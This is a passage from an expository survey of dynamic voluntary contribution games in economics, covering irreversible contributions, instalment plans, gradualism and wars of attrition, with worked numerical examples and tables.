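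| Welfare in the lowest equilibrium with withdrawals | 121 | 183 |
| Welfare without withdrawals | 235 | 395 |

With three agents, banning withdrawals multiplies the final stock by nine, but the stock is still only a ninth of the efficient one. The ban almost doubles welfare, from 27 per cent of the efficient level in the lowest equilibrium with withdrawals to 52 per cent. With five agents, welfare rises from 18 to 39 per cent.

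The size of this gain depends on which equilibrium agents would play if they could withdraw. Battaglini and colleagues predict the lowest steady state in that case because it is the only one with strict preferences. But a stock of 64 is also an equilibrium steady state when withdrawals are allowed, and agents who coordinated on it would gain nothing from a ban on withdrawals. The prediction for irreversible contributions does not rest on strict preferences, since it requires agents to be indifferent as the stock approaches 64. The theory gives stronger support for the claim that irreversibility removes the bad equilibria than for the claim that it improves on the equilibrium agents would otherwise have played.

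### Why accumulation is slow

Three agents who together have an income of 60 per period could build a stock of 64 in two periods. In equilibrium, they contribute about 21 in the first period, less than 6 in the second and less than 4 in the third. After ten periods the stock is 43.6, whereas the planner would have reached 576. Once the stock reaches 60, the group adds only about 0.03 per period.

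Agents hold back because each contribution partly replaces later ones. Suppose the group planned to reach a stock of 64 next period whatever the stock today. An agent who contributed one more unit now would reduce the group's total contribution next period by one unit, but their own by only a third of a unit. For contributing to be worthwhile, an extra unit today must also increase next period's stock, so the group cannot go straight to its final level from every starting stock.

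In this model, the stock therefore reaches its steady state in finite time only in the lowest equilibrium, where it jumps to 7.1 in the first period. In the higher equilibria, once the stock is near its steady state, roughly a fraction 1 − s of the remaining gap closes each period, which is about half the gap when the steady state is 16. When the steady state is 64, s equals 1, and the fraction shrinks towards zero as the stock rises.

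The delay accounts for a large part of the welfare loss. If the three agents built 64 units as fast as their income allowed and then stopped, welfare would be 318, which is 83 more than the equilibrium's 235. Stopping at 64 units instead of 576 lowers welfare by a further 131.

### Patience and the efficient steady state

Nunnari's result that patience brings the highest steady state close to the efficient stock holds with or without withdrawals.

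Patience helps because it makes a unit's purchase price less important relative to its upkeep. At the highest steady state, an agent who adds a unit that the group maintains forever pays the whole purchase price but only 1/n of the upkeep. The planner, who counts everyone's benefits and costs, in effect divides both among all n agents. The two calculations therefore differ only in the purchase price, which is paid once and matters little to a very patient agent compared with upkeep that continues forever.

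This reasoning applies only if the good needs upkeep. Without depreciation, the purchase price is the only cost, and patience does not reduce the proportional gap. The table shows the steady states for three agents with a benefit of 4√g, assuming the group has enough income to maintain them.

| Discount factor | Highest steady state, 10% depreciation | Efficient stock, 10% depreciation | Highest steady state, no depreciation | Efficient stock, no depreciation |
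|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 53 | 341 | 64 | 576 |
| 0.9 | 237 | 997 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 0.99 | 2,163 | 3,030 | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| 0.999 | 3,400 | 3,536 | 4,000,000 | 36,000,000 |

With 10 per cent depreciation, the highest steady state rises from 16 to 96 per cent of the efficient stock. Without depreciation, it stays at one ninth of the efficient stock, and for n agents it would stay at 1/n². Nunnari states the result for any rate of depreciation, but with this benefit function the result fails when the rate is exactly zero.

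The exception also affects the stronger claim that, for irreversible goods, all steady states become efficient as agents become patient and depreciation vanishes. Vanishing depreciation removes the low equilibria, but it also removes the shared upkeep that makes the highest one efficient. In the example, even the highest steady state approaches efficiency only if 1 − δ becomes small relative to d. Patient agents can therefore still fall well short of the efficient level if the good wears out slowly enough.

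### With punishment, the ranking reverses

The ability to withdraw becomes useful if agents can condition on past behaviour. Battaglini and colleagues consider a history-dependent equilibrium in which everyone follows the planner's path until someone departs from it. Play then switches permanently to the lowest Markov equilibrium, and the agents together consume almost the entire stock.

Agents are most tempted to cheat when the stock is complete. At 576 units, one of three agents can withdraw and consume 192. In the next period, the others join in and the stock falls to 7.1, where it stays. The threat of this collapse deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.80 with three agents or 0.86 with five. At the example's δ of 0.75, it cannot support the efficient stock, but it can support about 520 units with three agents and about 1,330 with five. Harsher punishments might support more, since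 Battaglini and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the harshest possible.

With irreversible contributions, no history-dependent equilibrium follows the efficient path, however patient the agents are. This is a special case of a more general theorem by Steven Matthews. Agents can no longer punish a deviation by destroying the stock. The worst they can do is stop contributing, and this threat weakens as the stock nears completion.

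The problem appears in the planner's last step with three agents, when the stock is 540 after nine periods and each agent should contribute 12 to bring it to 576. An agent who gives nothing saves 12 and loses only about 4 in benefits, even if the others never contribute again and the stock stays at 564 forever. Greater patience does not help, because the efficient stock is larger for more patient agents, and the last unit of it is still worth to each agent only 1/n of its cost.

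The lowest Markov equilibrium is an effective threat because its outcome is poor. If agents respond only to the stock, the possibility of withdrawal discourages contributions, so irreversible goods should accumulate further than reversible ones. If sufficiently patient agents coordinate on the best history-dependent equilibrium, reversible goods should do at least as well as irreversible ones, because the group can threaten to consume them. Battaglini and colleagues designed their experiment around these opposite predictions.

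## Small steps towards a fixed goal when everyone sees who gave

In Battaglini and colleagues' irreversible game, the threat to stop giving is too weak to support the planner's path. That threat can still support substantial giving if the group splits the work into instalments, so that each agent always has something left to lose. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that small steps could build trust this way, but in the first formal model they often fail to do so.

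### Taking turns on an all-or-nothing project

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied two partners who take turns contributing to a project until it is complete. Contributions are sunk when made. The game has a unique equilibrium path, on which the partners may leave a worthwhile project unfinished. They contribute nothing if neither would be willing to complete the project alone.

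Suppose two partners take turns contributing to a project that needs 100 units. It is worth nothing until it is complete, and then it is worth 70 to each of them. The discount factor is 0.9, and both partners follow the same rule. When 7 units or fewer remain, the partner whose turn it is finishes the project, because waiting a round for the other to finish it would lose a tenth of 70. When slightly more than 7 remain, that partner gives just enough to bring the remainder down to 7. The most a partner will give at this stage is about 12 units, since a partner who waits can expect the other to make the same contribution next round. One round earlier the limit is 9.7 units, which is 0.81 of 12, and the limit shrinks by the same factor with each round further back.

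These amounts add up to 70 however many rounds there are, so a project costing 100 never starts, although it is worth 140 to the pair. More patience only makes the steps smaller. The partners in Admati and Perry's model also face rising marginal costs, which would be a reason to spread contributions out even without free riding.

The result depends on the partners being alike. If the project is worth 60 to one and 70 to the other, the same backward reasoning implies that the second partner will finish it alone whenever 70 units or fewer remain. The first partner expects this and opens with 30. The project is complete after two contributions, but the second partner contributes 70, which is all the project is worth to them. Compte and Jehiel (2003) analysed an all-or-nothing project of this kind. According to Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, only one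 final division of the cost is possible in their game if agents are patient enough. Without discounting, many divisions are possible.

Admati and Perry compared their game with a "subscription game", in which partners pay only once their pledges cover the full cost. This payment rule essentially removes the inefficiency. But many groups cannot arrange such a guarantee, particularly when members contribute labour rather than money.

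### An instalment plan

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) models a project that everyone can contribute to in every round and that produces some benefits before it is finished. Agents see only the group's total contribution each round. In this setting, self-interested agents can come close to completing projects that none of them would complete alone.

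Suppose each unit costs its giver 1 and, up to a total of 100 units, gives each of two agents a stream of benefits worth 0.7. Units do not wear out. The pair's net gain is 0.4 per unit, so the planner buys all 100 units immediately, for a total gain of 40.

If the agents respond only to the stock, then in the simplest equilibrium nobody ever gives, since an agent who gives 1 gets back only 0.7. A rule under which each agent fills a fixed share of the remaining gap does not help, because it only adds dynamic free riding.

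Completing the project in one step also fails. If each agent gives 50, each ends up with 70 − 50 = 20. An agent who gives nothing gets 35 from the other's contribution, and the other can't retaliate because it has no further contributions to withhold.

Now suppose they plan a series of shrinking instalments, and both understand that if either falls short, neither will ever give again. An agent who gives x this round loses 0.3x on it. In return, the other agent gives an instalment of y next round, which is worth 0.7y. If the agent will be just willing to continue next round as well, the rest of the plan adds nothing to the comparison, and giving is worthwhile if

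0.9 × 0.7 × y ≥ 0.3 × x.

Each instalment must therefore be at least 0.476 times the previous one. Summing the gains from all future instalments gives the same minimum. If each instalment is q times the previous one, following the plan is worth −0.3x + 0.4x[0.9q + (0.9q)² + …] more than stopping. This difference is zero when 0.9q = 3/7, or q = 0.476.

The pair wants to contribute as much as possible up front, so the best plan uses this ratio. Each agent's instalments must add up to 50, so the first is 50 × (1 − 0.476) = 26.2.

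| Round | Each agent gives | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 89.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 94.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 97.6 |

The first round produces a gain of 0.4 × 52.4, or 21.0. Each later round's discounted gain is 3/7 of the previous round's, so the total is 21.0/(1 − 3/7) = 36.7, which is 92 per cent of the efficient gain. The stock never reaches 100, but the shortfall soon becomes negligible.

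| Discount factor | Each instalment as a share of the last | Share of the project built in round 1 | Share of the efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.714 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.571 | 43% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.476 | 52% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.433 | 57% | 99% |

At a discount factor of 3/7 or less, each instalment would have to be at least as large as the one before. The total would eventually exceed any cap, so no plan works and nobody gives. Marx and Matthews constructed the plan and showed that it is nearly efficient when δ is close to 1. Lockwood and Thomas (1999), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, proved that for two agents, no symmetric equilibrium does better than this plan above the critical discount factor, and nobody contributes in any equilibrium below it. Dividing the cost unequally doesn't raise the pair's total gain either.

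A discount factor of 0.99 here represents shorter rounds, not a lower interest rate. At δ = 0.9, a benefit worth 0.7 in total is a flow of 0.07 per round. If the interest rate fell until δ was 0.99, the same flow would be worth 7, and each agent would be willing to pay for the units alone. If instead the rounds were about a tenth as long, the flow per round would fall to 0.007 and the total would stay at 0.7. The free-rider problem would be as severe as before, but the agents could respond to each other sooner. Matthews stresses this interpretation for the whole class of games.

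### What happens at the finishing line

The example has a kink at completion, since the marginal benefit stays at 0.7 until the hundredth unit and then drops to zero. The plan also needs an unlimited number of rounds. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would give in it, so nobody would have a reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

A payoff jump at completion prevents the unravelling. Suppose finishing the project brings each agent a bonus worth 3, on top of the 0.7 per unit. In the last round, an agent will give up to 10 units to secure the bonus, because the net loss from giving them is 0.3 × 10 = 3. With a single round, the pair can therefore complete a project of at most 20 units. With two rounds, each agent will give up to 21 units in the first, because finishing is worth 7 to each next round and 0.9 × 7 = 0.3 × 21. Two rounds are therefore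 enough for 62 units and, by the same reasoning, three are enough for 150. Our project of 100 could go ahead with each agent giving 19, then 21, then 10.

A modest bonus for completing the project supports contributions many times its size, and the project is finished on a definite date. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) had laboratory subjects play one-round and multi-round versions of the game to test whether the extra rounds and the bonus raise giving.

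If benefits level off smoothly, however, the group must stop short of the efficient stock. Suppose one more unit is worth 0.9 − 0.004X to each of two agents, where X is the stock. The efficient stock is 100, where another unit is worth 0.5 to each agent and the pair breaks even. Lockwood and Thomas's formula implies that under the best symmetric plan the stock approaches only 93.4 at δ = 0.9, and 99.4 at δ = 0.99.

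The incentive condition explains the gap. When a unit is worth v to each agent, each instalment must be at least (1 − v)/(δv) times the last. This ratio rises as v falls and reaches 1 when v = 1/(1 + δ), or 0.526 at δ = 0.9. Below that value, instalments would have to grow to keep the agents willing to give, so a plan that settles down must do so before v falls below it. Near the efficient stock, the pair gains almost nothing from further joint giving, while an agent who withholds a unit still saves a net amount of nearly half its cost. Matthews extended the result to any number of agents, unequal payoffs and every equilibrium.

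### Why contributions that cannot be withdrawn come slowly

Lockwood and Thomas derived their results for a wider class of games, in which each agent chooses a level of cooperation that can rise but never fall. When an agent cooperates more, it always lowers its own payoff and raises the other's. In one of their examples, nuclear disarmament, two countries might both gain from destroying all their weapons at once, but each would prefer to keep its own while the other disarms, and a country that has destroyed all its weapons can no longer withhold further disarmament.

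In any equilibrium of this model with some cooperation, cooperation keeps rising but never reaches its limit. Agents can punish a defector only by withholding future increases. If cooperation reached its limit, no increases would be left to withhold, so an agent due to take the last step would lose by taking it.

Compte and Jehiel found gradualism in a different setting, a negotiation in which each concession improves what the other side would get if the talks broke down. Matthews credits their 2004 article with the most general treatment of gradualism.

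As in Battaglini and colleagues' game, being able to take back contributions strengthens both the temptation to defect and the punishment for it. Lockwood and Thomas show that when benefits are linear up to a cap, the stronger punishment always outweighs the stronger temptation.

The effect is large in the instalment example. If each agent can take back and consume up to a tenth of their own accumulated contributions each round, the pair can complete the project in the first round at δ = 0.9. Each agent gets 20 by giving 50 and leaving it in place. An agent who gives nothing enjoys the other's 50 units while they last, but the other withdraws a tenth of what remains each round, so the benefit is worth 18.4 instead of 35. The critical discount factor is still 3/7, and agents with a lower δ give nothing whether or not they can withdraw.

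### Which divisions of the cost are possible

With more than two agents, the group also has to divide the cost so that everyone keeps contributing. Gale (2001) studied this question in what he called monotone games, where actions can only increase over time and agents care only about the eventual outcome. In his model, an outcome is achievable if some path leads to it and no agent would do better at any point on that path by going on alone. Fully efficient outcomes can meet this condition. Matthews asked how much of this result holds when agents discount the future.

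Matthews found that an outcome is not achievable if every member of some subgroup would prefer a smaller set of contributions in which outsiders give nothing. He uses the term "undercore" for the outcomes that pass this test and in which no agent wants to contribute more alone. The efficient outcomes in the undercore are exactly the core, which is the standard concept of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by itself.

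If a third agent with the same marginal value of 0.9 − 0.004X joins the smooth example, the efficient stock rises to 141.7, which is worth 87.4 to each agent. If two of them pay for all of it, each contributes 70.8 and has a net gain of 16.5 compared with nobody giving. A folk theorem for repeated games would typically allow this outcome if the agents were patient. But if the two contribute equally along the way, they reach a point where each has given 50 and has a net gain of 20. Paying for the rest themselves would reduce that gain, so they stop there. The stock can approach the efficient level only if the third agent bears at least 6.9 units of the cost.

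Matthews also proved a partial converse. If benefits are smooth and nobody ever wants to contribute alone, agents can get arbitrarily close to any outcome in the undercore once rounds are short enough. Whether they move simultaneously or in turn makes almost no difference. Admati and Perry's pessimistic result therefore comes from combining turn-taking with an all-or-nothing project.

The same sequence of contributions works for all sufficiently short rounds. An earlier version of the paper, Matthews (2008), *Achievable Outcomes in Smooth Dynamic Contribution Games*, describes the outcome as arriving in a "twinkling of the eye". Contributions still have to come in steps, but players lose little from the delay if each step takes a day instead of a year.

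### Would the giving really stop?

The instalment plan works only if agents see contributions accurately and believe that a shortfall would end all giving. According to *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023), Guéron (2015) proved that smooth noise in what agents observe can rule out any investment beyond the individually rational level.

The threat to stop is credible. If the other agent has stopped for good, a unit costs 1 and returns only 0.7, so stopping is the best response. Battaglini and colleagues point out that games of this type always have a continuation in which everyone stops, and that it is the worst one available. The threat is simpler here than in their own model, where agents want to contribute something even if nobody else does.

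The agents might still talk after a shortfall. Suppose one gives nothing in round 1 while the other gives 26.2. They then have 73.8 units left to build and face the original problem on a smaller scale. Each would gain 13.5 by starting a new plan, so stopping permanently would hurt both and help neither. But if they would start again on equal terms, an agent does better by withholding. The agent who withheld gets 18.3 from the other's first instalment and 12.2, after discounting, from the new plan. The total is 30.5, compared with 18.3 from following the original plan. An agent who expects to be forgiven in this way will not give, so the plan collapses.

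The pair can avoid this by making the offender go first. After the shortfall, the offender must give 38.7 units alone, and the other agent waits until it does. The two then alternate, each giving 0.476 times the previous contribution. The offender breaks even, as it would if giving stopped permanently, so withholding in round 1 brings no advantage. The innocent agent gains 27.1, twice as much as from an equal restart, so it has good reason to refuse one. No equilibrium for the remaining 73.8 units gives the pair a larger total gain, so none would make both better off.

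At least in this example, the instalment plan still works when the agents can renegotiate, but it needs a different punishment, which requires them to agree on who fell short. Two agents can work this out from the total because each knows their own contribution. In a larger group, the agents can tell from the total that somebody withheld, but not who. They can respond by all stopping their contributions, but they can't make the offender contribute first.

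If the agents take turns from the outset, they do not need records of past conduct. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (1997), an earlier version of Marx and Matthews's paper, reports that some equilibria of this kind are Markov perfect. In the example, one agent could be responsible for the first 52.4 units, the other for the next 24.9, the first for the next 11.9, and so on. If the responsible agent gives nothing, the stock stays within that agent's range and the other keeps waiting. The pair again obtains 92 per cent of the efficient gain, but all of it goes to the agent who moves second.

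## One indivisible contribution: the war of attrition

An instalment plan works only if agents can split the contribution, but some jobs need exactly one person. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) gives the examples of getting up at night to quiet a baby, cleaning a shared toilet and chairing a university department, where each agent waits for another to volunteer.

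In a war of attrition, two rivals hold out for a prize until one gives up. John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and Bliss and Nalebuff applied it to public goods in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (1984). In their version, players hold out to avoid making the contribution themselves, but holding out means waiting longer for the good.

### How long two agents wait

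Suppose a good is worth B to each of two agents from the moment one of them provides it. Providing it costs that agent c, which is less than B, and both agents discount the future at rate r. In the worked example, B = 10, c = 5 and r = 0.1. The planner has one agent provide the good immediately, so total welfare is 2B − c = 15.

If both agents planned to give at the same known date, each would gain by waiting a moment longer. In a symmetric equilibrium they must therefore randomise. Let λ be the rate at which each concedes, meaning the chance per unit of time that the agent gives if nobody has given yet. An agent who waits for a short time dt has a chance λdt of being spared the cost c, but loses r(B − c)dt because their own net benefit comes later. The agent is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so

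λ = r(B − c)/c.

In the example, each agent concedes at rate 0.1. The combined rate is 0.2, so the expected delay is 1/0.2 = 5 units of time.

Each agent is always willing to give immediately, so each has an expected payoff of 5, the payoff from giving immediately. Total welfare is 10 instead of 15, the same as if both agents had contributed at the start. The group eventually gets the good with probability 1, so the whole loss comes from delay.

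Agents take longer to volunteer when the job costs more. If c rises to 8, the expected delay is 20 and the agents together obtain only 4 of a possible 12.

The effect of patience depends on whether B changes with r. If B stays at 10 while r falls to 0.01, the expected delay rises to 50, but welfare remains 10 because the lower discount rate offsets the longer wait. If the good instead yields a flow of 1 per unit of time forever, the same fall in r raises B to 100. The expected delay then drops to 2.6, and welfare is 190, compared with an efficient level of 195.

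### Larger groups

With n agents, each waits for any of the other n − 1 to give. The condition becomes (n − 1)λc = r(B − c), and the expected delay is

(n − 1)/n × c/(r(B − c)).

| Agents | Each agent's concession rate | Expected delay | Welfare | Efficient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 6.7 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 8.0 | 25 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 9.0 | 50 | 95 |

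An agent is willing to wait only if the others together concede at rate 0.1, whatever the group's size. The group's total rate is 0.1 plus the agent's own rate, which shrinks as the group grows. The delay therefore rises towards 10, and welfare falls towards half of the efficient level.

A larger group also hinders provision in the static version, often called the volunteer's dilemma, where agents decide simultaneously and only once. In the symmetric equilibrium with B = 10 and c = 5, two agents each volunteer with probability one half, so nobody volunteers a quarter of the time. In very large groups, nobody volunteers about half the time. However, *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) reports that a larger group may be more likely to provide the good if the cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers and is low enough to begin with.

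### One agent gives at once

The game also has equilibria without delay. If the first agent plans never to give, the second agent's best response is to give immediately, since 5 now is better than 5 later or nothing. And if the second agent plans to give at every date, the first has no reason to give. The second agent gets 5 and the first gets 10, which add up to the efficient 15. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that any member of a group can be the volunteer in such an equilibrium, and that the others' refusals are credible at every date. Stricter equilibrium concepts that allow for small mistakes do not rule out any of these outcomes.

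*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) characterises every equilibrium of the two-player game for a wide range of payoffs. L(t) is the payoff of a player who concedes first at time t, and F(t) is the payoff of a player whose opponent concedes first at t. L falls over time and F is always above L. Whenever both players randomise, each concedes at the rate −L′/(F − L), calculated from the opponent's payoffs. The numerator is the rate at which the opponent loses by waiting, and the denominator is what the opponent gains if the player concedes first. In the public-good example, this rate is r(B − c)/c.

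They also found a continuum of equilibria between immediate giving and symmetric waiting. In these, one player concedes at time zero with some probability q. If that player doesn't, both then concede at the usual rates. In the example, the player who might concede at time zero still expects 5, while the other expects 5 + 5q. Total welfare ranges from 10 at q = 0 to almost 15 as q approaches 1, so the symmetric equilibrium has the lowest welfare of these equilibria.

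Two agents could avoid the problem by tossing a coin in public. The loser gives at once and the winner never gives, so each agent's expected payoff before the toss is 7.5. The loser has no reason to break the agreement if they expect the winner never to give.

### Who gives when costs differ

When two agents with different costs randomise how long they wait, the one with the higher cost is more likely to concede first, because each agent's concession rate has to keep the *other* agent indifferent. If the costs are 4 and 6, the higher-cost agent concedes at rate 0.15 and the lower-cost agent at 0.067, so the higher-cost agent volunteers 69 per cent of the time. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this type of equilibrium "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989) also found it troubling. They suggested that the weaker player should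 concede immediately. In a public-good game, the weaker player is the one with the lower cost, who has less to gain from holding out and more to lose from delay.

Bilodeau and Slivinski derive that outcome from a final date. Suppose the good yields each agent a flow of 1 until a common end date, after which it is useless, and providing it costs one agent 5 and the other 4.9. Once 6.9 units of time remain, the higher-cost agent will no longer give, because the remaining benefits don't cover the cost. The lower-cost agent remains willing until 6.7 units are left. Between those two times, the lower-cost agent knows that nobody else will ever give, and so gives at once.

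The higher-cost agent foresees this and will wait whenever fewer than 13.9 units of time remain. The lower-cost agent then also gains nothing by waiting during that time, so it would contribute as soon as that period began. Repeating the argument extends the result back another 6.9 units at each step, until it reaches the start of the game. The lower-cost agent therefore contributes immediately, even if the end date is very distant and the difference in cost is tiny.

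With more than two agents, the volunteer is the one who would remain willing to give until the latest date. This is usually the agent with the highest benefit-to-cost ratio, or the one who will enjoy the good for longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski conclude that professors near retirement are less likely to chair their departments than junior colleagues. Agents' preferences about how others would do the job don't affect who volunteers, as long as each agent would rather let anyone else do it than do it themselves.

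They also conclude that the most impatient agent volunteers, other things being equal. This is correct only for agents with the same benefit–cost ratio, which, as they define it, already includes the discount rate. If two agents have the same cost and receive the same flow of benefits, the more patient one volunteers. With a cost of 5, an agent who discounts at 0.05 remains willing to volunteer until 5.8 time units before the end, compared with 6.9 for one who discounts at 0.1.

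Bilodeau and Slivinski regard their outcome as the most plausible one even without an end date, since the infinite game is the limit of longer and longer finite games. But the backward reasoning works only if the agents differ. Hendricks and colleagues show that randomised waiting can remain an equilibrium with a final date if both players would stop conceding at the same time, which they expect only in symmetric games. For example, two agents who both have a cost of 5 and face an end date 20 units away can each concede at rate 0.1 until 6.9 units remain, and then stop. With these strategies, there is about a 7 per cent chance that neither ever gives.

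The argument also requires agents to have a lot of foresight. *Volunteering a Public Service* reports experimental data on the game that contradict the idea that subjects saw this solution as the obvious way to play.

### When agents know only their own cost

In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, the good is worth the same to everyone, but each agent's cost of providing it is private information. Agents with higher costs wait longer, so the one with the lowest cost volunteers. No agent needs to randomise, because the others don't know its cost and so can't predict when it will volunteer.

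To see how long they wait, suppose two agents have independent costs that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, with B = 10 and r = 0.1 as before. Let t(c) be the date at which an agent with cost c gives. An agent who has reached that date knows that the other's cost is above c, since the other would otherwise have given already. If the agent waits slightly longer, the other gives at a rate of 1/(10 − c) divided by t′(c). As before, this rate times c must equal r(10 − c), which gives

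t′(c) = 10c/(10 − c)².

An agent with no cost gives immediately, so t(0) = 0 and

t(c) = 10 × [c/(10 − c) + ln(1 − c/10)].

An agent with a cost of 2 waits 0.3 units of time, one with a cost of 5 waits 3.1, and one with a cost of 8 waits 23.9. The average delay until one of them contributes is 5, the same as when both agents are known to have a cost of 5.

The average delay now falls with group size instead of rising, because a large group probably includes somebody whose cost is close to zero and who has little reason to wait. With n agents the average delay is 10/n, so ten agents wait for 1 unit of time on average, compared with 9 when everyone is known to have a cost of 5. Their welfare is about 92 per cent of the efficient level instead of 53 per cent. If costs are instead spread evenly between 4 and 6, nobody's cost is close to zero, and the average delay rises from 4.5 with two agents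 towards 6.7 in very large groups.

With two agents and costs between 0 and 10, waiting reveals which agent has the lower cost, but the delay loses more welfare than choosing that agent gains. Average welfare is 14.0, compared with an efficient 16.7. If the same agent always contributed at once, whatever their cost, it would be 15.0. Always choosing the lower-cost agent without delay would add 1.7 to this, but the waiting needed to identify that agent lowers welfare by 2.6.

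Private information does not guarantee that the agent with the lowest cost gives, either. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that the game generally also has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria. In the example, one agent may always give immediately because it expects the other never to give, even if its own cost is 9 and the other's is 1.

Myatt asked which equilibrium survives if threatening to hold out forever carries even a small expected loss. He changed the game in several ways, for instance by adding a distant time limit or a small chance that each player is unable to concede. Each change leaves a single equilibrium. As the change becomes negligible, the player whose valuation others believe tends to be lower, judged by the upper tails of the two distributions, almost always concedes at once, and that player's true valuation hardly matters.

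The job of providing a public good therefore falls to whoever has a reputation for finding it easy, even if somebody else would find it easier. This gives agents an incentive to appear busy or incompetent. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger, so an agent whom the others know little about is more likely to escape the job.

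The prediction of instant concession holds only if the changes are very small. If the chance that players cannot concede is larger, for example, the weaker player gives up quickly but not instantly. Some waiting also remains if the players are nearly alike.

### When the stakes change at random

In the examples so far, only the time changes while agents wait. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, let payoffs vary randomly. In his main example, two firms share a market that may be too small for both, and each hopes the other will leave. Both stay while revenue is reasonably high, even at a small loss, because revenue may recover. At lower revenues, each firm leaves at a rate equal to its rival's running losses divided by what the rival would gain from having the market to itself. If revenue falls so far that even a monopolist would close, both leave immediately.

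Steg's result also applies to a public good whose value fluctuates. Suppose B has no trend but varies by about 20 per cent per unit of time, while c = 5 and r = 0.1. Because nobody can undo a contribution, an agent acting alone does best to wait until B reaches 7.8 rather than give as soon as B exceeds 5. In the symmetric equilibrium, two agents also wait until B reaches 7.8, and above that level each concedes at the familiar rate of r(B − c)/c. The planner counts both agents' benefits, so it gives once B reaches 3.9.

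The agents now lose welfare because they start conceding too late and then wait for each other. If B is 5 today, the planner gives at once and welfare is 5.0. If one agent is certain to be the giver, that agent waits until B reaches 7.8, and expected welfare is 3.1. In the symmetric equilibrium, it is 1.6.

Steg's agents are identical. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, combined differences between the players with payoffs that move randomly, and concluded that only equilibria without randomisation remain, however small the differences and random movements are. If either is absent, equilibria with randomised waiting still exist.

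The public-good example shows why such a small difference matters. Let the agents' costs of contributing be 4.9 and 5. Acting alone, the lower-cost agent would contribute at B = 7.64 and the higher-cost agent at B = 7.79. Suppose both try to randomise whenever B is above 7.79. Each is then indifferent between contributing and waiting, so neither expects a higher payoff than it would get by contributing.

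Suppose B falls into the gap between 7.64 and 7.79. The higher-cost agent no longer wants to give. The lower-cost agent gives for certain, because it loses by waiting and would gain nothing from B rising again. Just above the gap, the higher-cost agent therefore prefers to wait, since a slight fall in B would make the other agent give. The lower-cost agent then has no reason to wait there either, and the range in which it gives for certain spreads upwards until no randomisation is left. With a constant benefit, this unravelling never starts because B cannot move into the gap.

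Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, dispute the conclusion that waiting must disappear. They agree that unequal players cannot randomise over a range of market conditions, but show that a player can randomise at isolated points. In their two-firm example, the firm that would receive less from selling its assets may leave each time market conditions fall to a particular level. The other firm leaves for certain only at an even lower level.

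The unravelling stops because the second firm is no longer indifferent near that point. There is a real chance that its rival will leave, so it is willing to bear losses for a while. In the public-good version, the higher-cost agent would sometimes contribute when B is exactly 7.79, and the lower-cost agent would hold out in the hope of that contribution until B reached some higher level.

An outsider could tell the two kinds of waiting apart by the firms' market values. Décamps and colleagues predict that the values of unequal firms move in opposite directions during the conflict, because good news about one firm's chance of outlasting its rival is bad news for the other. When identical firms randomise, both values stay constant at what the firms would get by leaving.

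More recent work makes randomised waiting harder to dismiss. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024), in *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition*, prove that a Markov equilibrium exists in a model of this kind if players may randomise, and give an example that has none without randomisation. *On the existence of Markovian randomized equilibria in Dynkin games of war-of-attrition-type* (2024) also proves existence, under somewhat different conditions. Small differences between agents therefore rule out smooth, symmetric waiting, but not every form of delay.

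Even where delay disappears, the wrong agent may give. Décamps and colleagues cite Pauli Murto's (2004) result that the firm with more reason to stay in a declining market may leave first. In the public-good example, an agent certain to be the giver still waits until B reaches about 7.8, twice the planner's threshold. Kwon (2019), in *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, finds that differences between agents can also reduce delay when they can contribute any amount.

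## A decaying stock hit by random shocks

Kwon studied two agents who maintain a stock that decays over time and fluctuates with random shocks, such as the reputation of a product they both sell. Unlike in a war of attrition, where a single contribution ends the game, the agents have to contribute repeatedly and can contribute any amount. Neither waits for the other to do the whole job, but both contribute slowly, and the stock is usually lower than one agent acting alone would allow.

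The game extends a model by Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow (1962), who treated advertising as investment in a stock of goodwill that depreciates if nobody advertises. Goodwill becomes a public good when several sellers share a product category. For example, Florida's orange juice advertising also helps juice importers, and Norway's salmon promotions have helped foreign competitors.

### What one agent would do, and what a planner would do

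The worked example uses Kwon's numbers. Without contributions, the stock Z falls by 1 per unit of time on average, and random shocks with a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time move it around this trend. Adding a unit costs k = 1. Each agent discounts at rate r = 1 and receives a flow payoff of

π(Z) = 1 − e^(−0.3Z),

which rises with the stock at a decreasing rate. The stock can be negative, since zero is just the level at which this payoff happens to be zero.

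Because the unit cost is constant, an agent acting alone does best by choosing a threshold θ and adding nothing while the stock is above it. If the stock starts below θ, the agent raises it to θ in one step. From then on, the agent adds just enough to keep the stock from falling below θ.

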